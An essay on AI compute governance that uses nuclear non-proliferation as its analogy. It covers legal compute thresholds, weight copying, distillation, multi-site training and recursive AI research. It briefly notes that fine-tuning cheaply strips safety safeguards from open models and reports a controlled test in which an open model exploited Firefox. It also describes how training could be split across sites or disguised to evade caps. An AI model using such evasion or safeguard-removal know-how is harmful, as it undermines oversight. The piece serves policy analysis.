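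Small models may benefit less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. The study attributes most of the measured progress up to 2023 to a few such changes, whose benefits grow with the size of the run. It extrapolates a long way from small experiments, so the exact share is doubtful. But if the pattern holds, someone with only a small cluster gains less from each year's progress than the headline estimates suggest.

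### The price of using a model

The cost of using AI, which is measured separately, is also falling. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

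These are prices for running finished models. They also reflect cheaper chips and competition between suppliers, which don't change the number of operations in a training run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by fivefold to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold of that to better algorithms. Prices drop fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye put the initial rate at 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years, perhaps because the first company to offer an ability can briefly charge extra for it.

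The 13-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to when a training run will fall below a legal limit. It is more useful for estimating how many people could afford to use a dangerous ability once a model has it.

### What happens to a fixed legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which took 100,000 chips 29 days in the earlier example. The total includes both the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

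If an ability first takes *C* operations and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes *C* ÷ *r*ᵗ operations after *t* years. The table applies this formula to a model exactly at each threshold. Its last column uses 758 H100s, the number at which the American rule on remote access begins to apply. Those chips could match the model at California's threshold in 29 days once the requirement had fallen 132-fold.

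| Yearly fall in compute | EU threshold model, two years later | California threshold model, two years later | Time until 758 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 years |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.2 years |

At Ho's tenfold rate, a model trained with less compute than the EU's threshold would, within a year, match one that California's law only just covers. The times in the last column are probably too short, because a run on 758 chips may miss efficiency gains that appear only in large runs.

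*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the size of the largest run increases tenfold in about 18 months. A fixed threshold therefore gradually comes to cover models that are no longer exceptional. It also misses efficient new models that can do what the first regulated models did. Missing them may be acceptable if defenders have already used the stronger models to prepare.

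Legislators expected some of this, so the European Commission can change the EU's threshold, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. But lowering a threshold brings in more developers, many of whom pose little risk. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, argues that a limit meant to last more than a few months would also need restrictions on research into better training methods. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

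An alternative is to set limits on what comes out of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit, because they would also lower the loss. Anthropic's chief science officer replied the next month in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming shared measures but pointing out that loss doesn't capture the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Regulators would also have to trust the company's measurement of loss, whereas they can estimate compute from the outside by counting chips.

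### A second copy

Every bomb of the Nagasaki type needs its own 6 kilograms of plutonium, which a wartime Hanford reactor took 24 to 28 days to produce at full power. By contrast, the weights of the largest open models total about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and anyone with a one-gigabit internet connection could copy them in a little over two hours.

A copy of a trained model is useless without chips, but it does not need many. A one-terabyte model fills the memory of 13 H100s, so two eight-chip servers could run it even if training it had taken 10,000 or 100,000 chips. A government that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need tens of thousands of chips, so controls on hardware would still hinder it.

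Copying also makes disarmament harder to verify. When a country dismantles a bomb, inspectors can weigh the plutonium and lock it up. Barnett calls the verified deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and produces saved checkpoints, and a developer could have hidden a copy before the inspectors arrived.

Sastry and colleagues otherwise find the comparison between chips and uranium encouraging, but they think it fails for published weights. Knowledge of bomb design has spread, but building a bomb still requires fissile material. North Korea could learn about Calder Hall from public documents, but it then had to build a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Someone who downloads a model's weights skips the most expensive stage of production and needs only moderate skill to use the model. Governments built nuclear controls piecemeal,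 often after a crisis. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules for AI must come earlier, because no one can recall published weights.

Safeguards inside the model offer limited protection. Klyman and Piliero note that users can remove them cheaply by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples.

### Open models and distillation

How much this matters depends on how good the published models are. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the gap between open-weight and closed models briefly closed in 2024 but reopened in 2025. The gap is still short by the standards of arms control. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models.

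Open-weight models can already do serious damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model used security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack the flaws those fixes repaired.

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance and used 3 per cent as much training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the original, so distillation can make a new model look more efficient than the whole process was. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, since a country cannot make plutonium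 by studying another country's bomb.

American developers have accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Ho thinks distillation may have helped DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less training compute.

As Ho acknowledges, distillation probably doesn't fully explain how Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to American ones with much less hardware, because falling compute requirements would have helped them anyway. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Distillation mainly helps a follower catch up, so a company that wants to overtake the strongest model has to find other methods.

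### Training at several sites

A developer can split a training run between data centres much as it would between groups of chips in one building. Each site trains a full copy of the model and regularly exchanges weight changes with the others.

Large companies already split training runs across data centres connected by fast private links. Google did this for its first Gemini Ultra model, and OpenAI did it for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is estimated to have used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If the chips did useful work 40 per cent of the time, the run would have taken between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. It is among the largest runs that a company has publicly said it split across data centres.

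Training runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. In March 2026 a group called Templar reported training Covenant-72B on computers that volunteers ran in different places. It was then the largest public model trained this way, with 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/200 of California's threshold.

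Slow connections are the main obstacle to training a model across several sites. For a model with 100 billion weights, one exchange at two bytes per weight is 200 gigabytes. This takes four seconds over a 400-gigabit link inside a cluster, but almost half an hour over a one-gigabit connection. Methods such as DiLoCo reduce how often the copies of the model exchange data, but the copies diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need more compute to reach the same quality. Synchronizing chips and replacing failed ones is also easier at a single site.

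The strongest reason to use several sites is that a single site may not have enough electricity or chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre, and lists Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia as having 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. A developer would need about 14 sites the size of Horinger to match Colossus 2.

A government that limited training would therefore have to consider small sites as well as large ones. Barnett discusses capping the memory of any cluster that inspectors do not monitor. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a cap of 1,280 gigabytes (16 H100s) would limit each site to models of about 80 billion weights. Sites could train a larger model by dividing it between them, but they would have to exchange data far more often. Internet providers could also look for the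 regular transfers that a run spread across sites produces, though a skilled operator might disguise them.

A weapons programme can also divide its work among several reactors, as the United States did with three at Hanford in 1945. But each reactor needs enough fuel to sustain a chain reaction, and all the used fuel has to go to a reprocessing plant.

### Is there anything like reprocessing?

No one can make a plutonium bomb without a reprocessing plant, a shielded building where workers separate the plutonium. If inspectors miss the reactor's military purpose, they can still look for this plant.

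The best candidate for a similar step in AI is post-training. After its first stage of training, a model can continue a text but cannot reliably follow instructions or carry out long tasks. Reinforcement learning on scored tasks improves both abilities. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, this training lets models do tasks that they previously could not do no matter how long they ran. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures of ability began to rise faster around the time that companies started using reinforcement learning more heavily. Companies also began letting models reason for longer in the same months, so the data cannot separate the two possible causes.

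Post-training can also use a lot of compute. A comment on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used almost as much compute as its first stage of training. If every dangerous ability needed a second run of that size, inspectors could look for those runs.

They would have trouble recognising it, though. Post-training uses the same chips and buildings as the first stage, and much of it consists of generating answers, which looks like serving customers. Separate sites can generate those answers with little communication between them, so the work is easier to spread out than the first stage. The same training also serves both civilian and military users. For example, training a model to find software flaws prepares it both to repair and to exploit them. Someone who downloads a finished open model can adapt it with a little fine-tuning,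 far less than the developer's original post-training.

The large first-stage run is therefore the most visible step, and it comes early. So Barnett's plan for restraint focuses on preventing the training of dangerous models, because controlling them afterwards would require monitoring every cluster that could run one.

### A first bomb and a better model

AI Frontiers' essay on non-proliferation argues that nuclear weapons and AI also give states different kinds of advantage. A country's first bomb changes its position at once, because even a crude one can deter an attack or destroy a city. The value of AI, like that of engines or electricity, depends on how well it works and how widely a country uses it. For example, an army whose model is slightly better at sorting intelligence reports gains a slight advantage.

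The contrast is mostly right but somewhat overstated. By August 1945 the United States had made barely enough plutonium for one test and one bomb, and it kept building reactors for the next two decades because the number of bombs also mattered. Still, no single AI model has changed a country's position as the first bomb did.

The essay concedes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, might give its creator a lasting lead. The usual argument is that AI could take over AI research. Better models would then find better methods, which would produce still better models, without waiting for new chips.

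Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research. In a simple model that Ho describes, each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, and progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1 and fades if it is less. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. If many improvements help only in larger training runs, as the transformer did, a shortage of chips could slow the loop. Ho thinks it probably would, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency in a single year at about 15 per cent.

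In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers this obstacle smaller. Training runs grow little in a few months, so if companies measure their progress that often, larger runs explain little of the progress they find. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress and asks them to publish the data.

AI already appears to be speeding up research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on the tests. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the most useful evidence.

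OpenAI's figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, so this does not mean that compute requirements were falling seven times faster. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum comment, suggests the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had struggled to enlarge its training runs for two years, then applied the accumulated research and spare compute all at once.

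A sudden lead would also have to last long enough for the leader to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years. An AI developer's rivals might steal the weights, distil the model, or reach the same ability a year later with a tenth of the compute. But if the leader's models were doing most of its research by then, rivals might not gain much by matching the previous year's model.

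The IAEA can plan its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium because that is known to be roughly enough for one bomb. No one knows which training run, if any, would produce a decisive advantage. Barnett warns that governments may recognise the point of decisive advantage only after passing it, and so recommends preparing early to track chips and monitor training. Preparation costs much less than a halt, but a government that waited for proof of danger before limiting training might still find that the model's weights had already spread.
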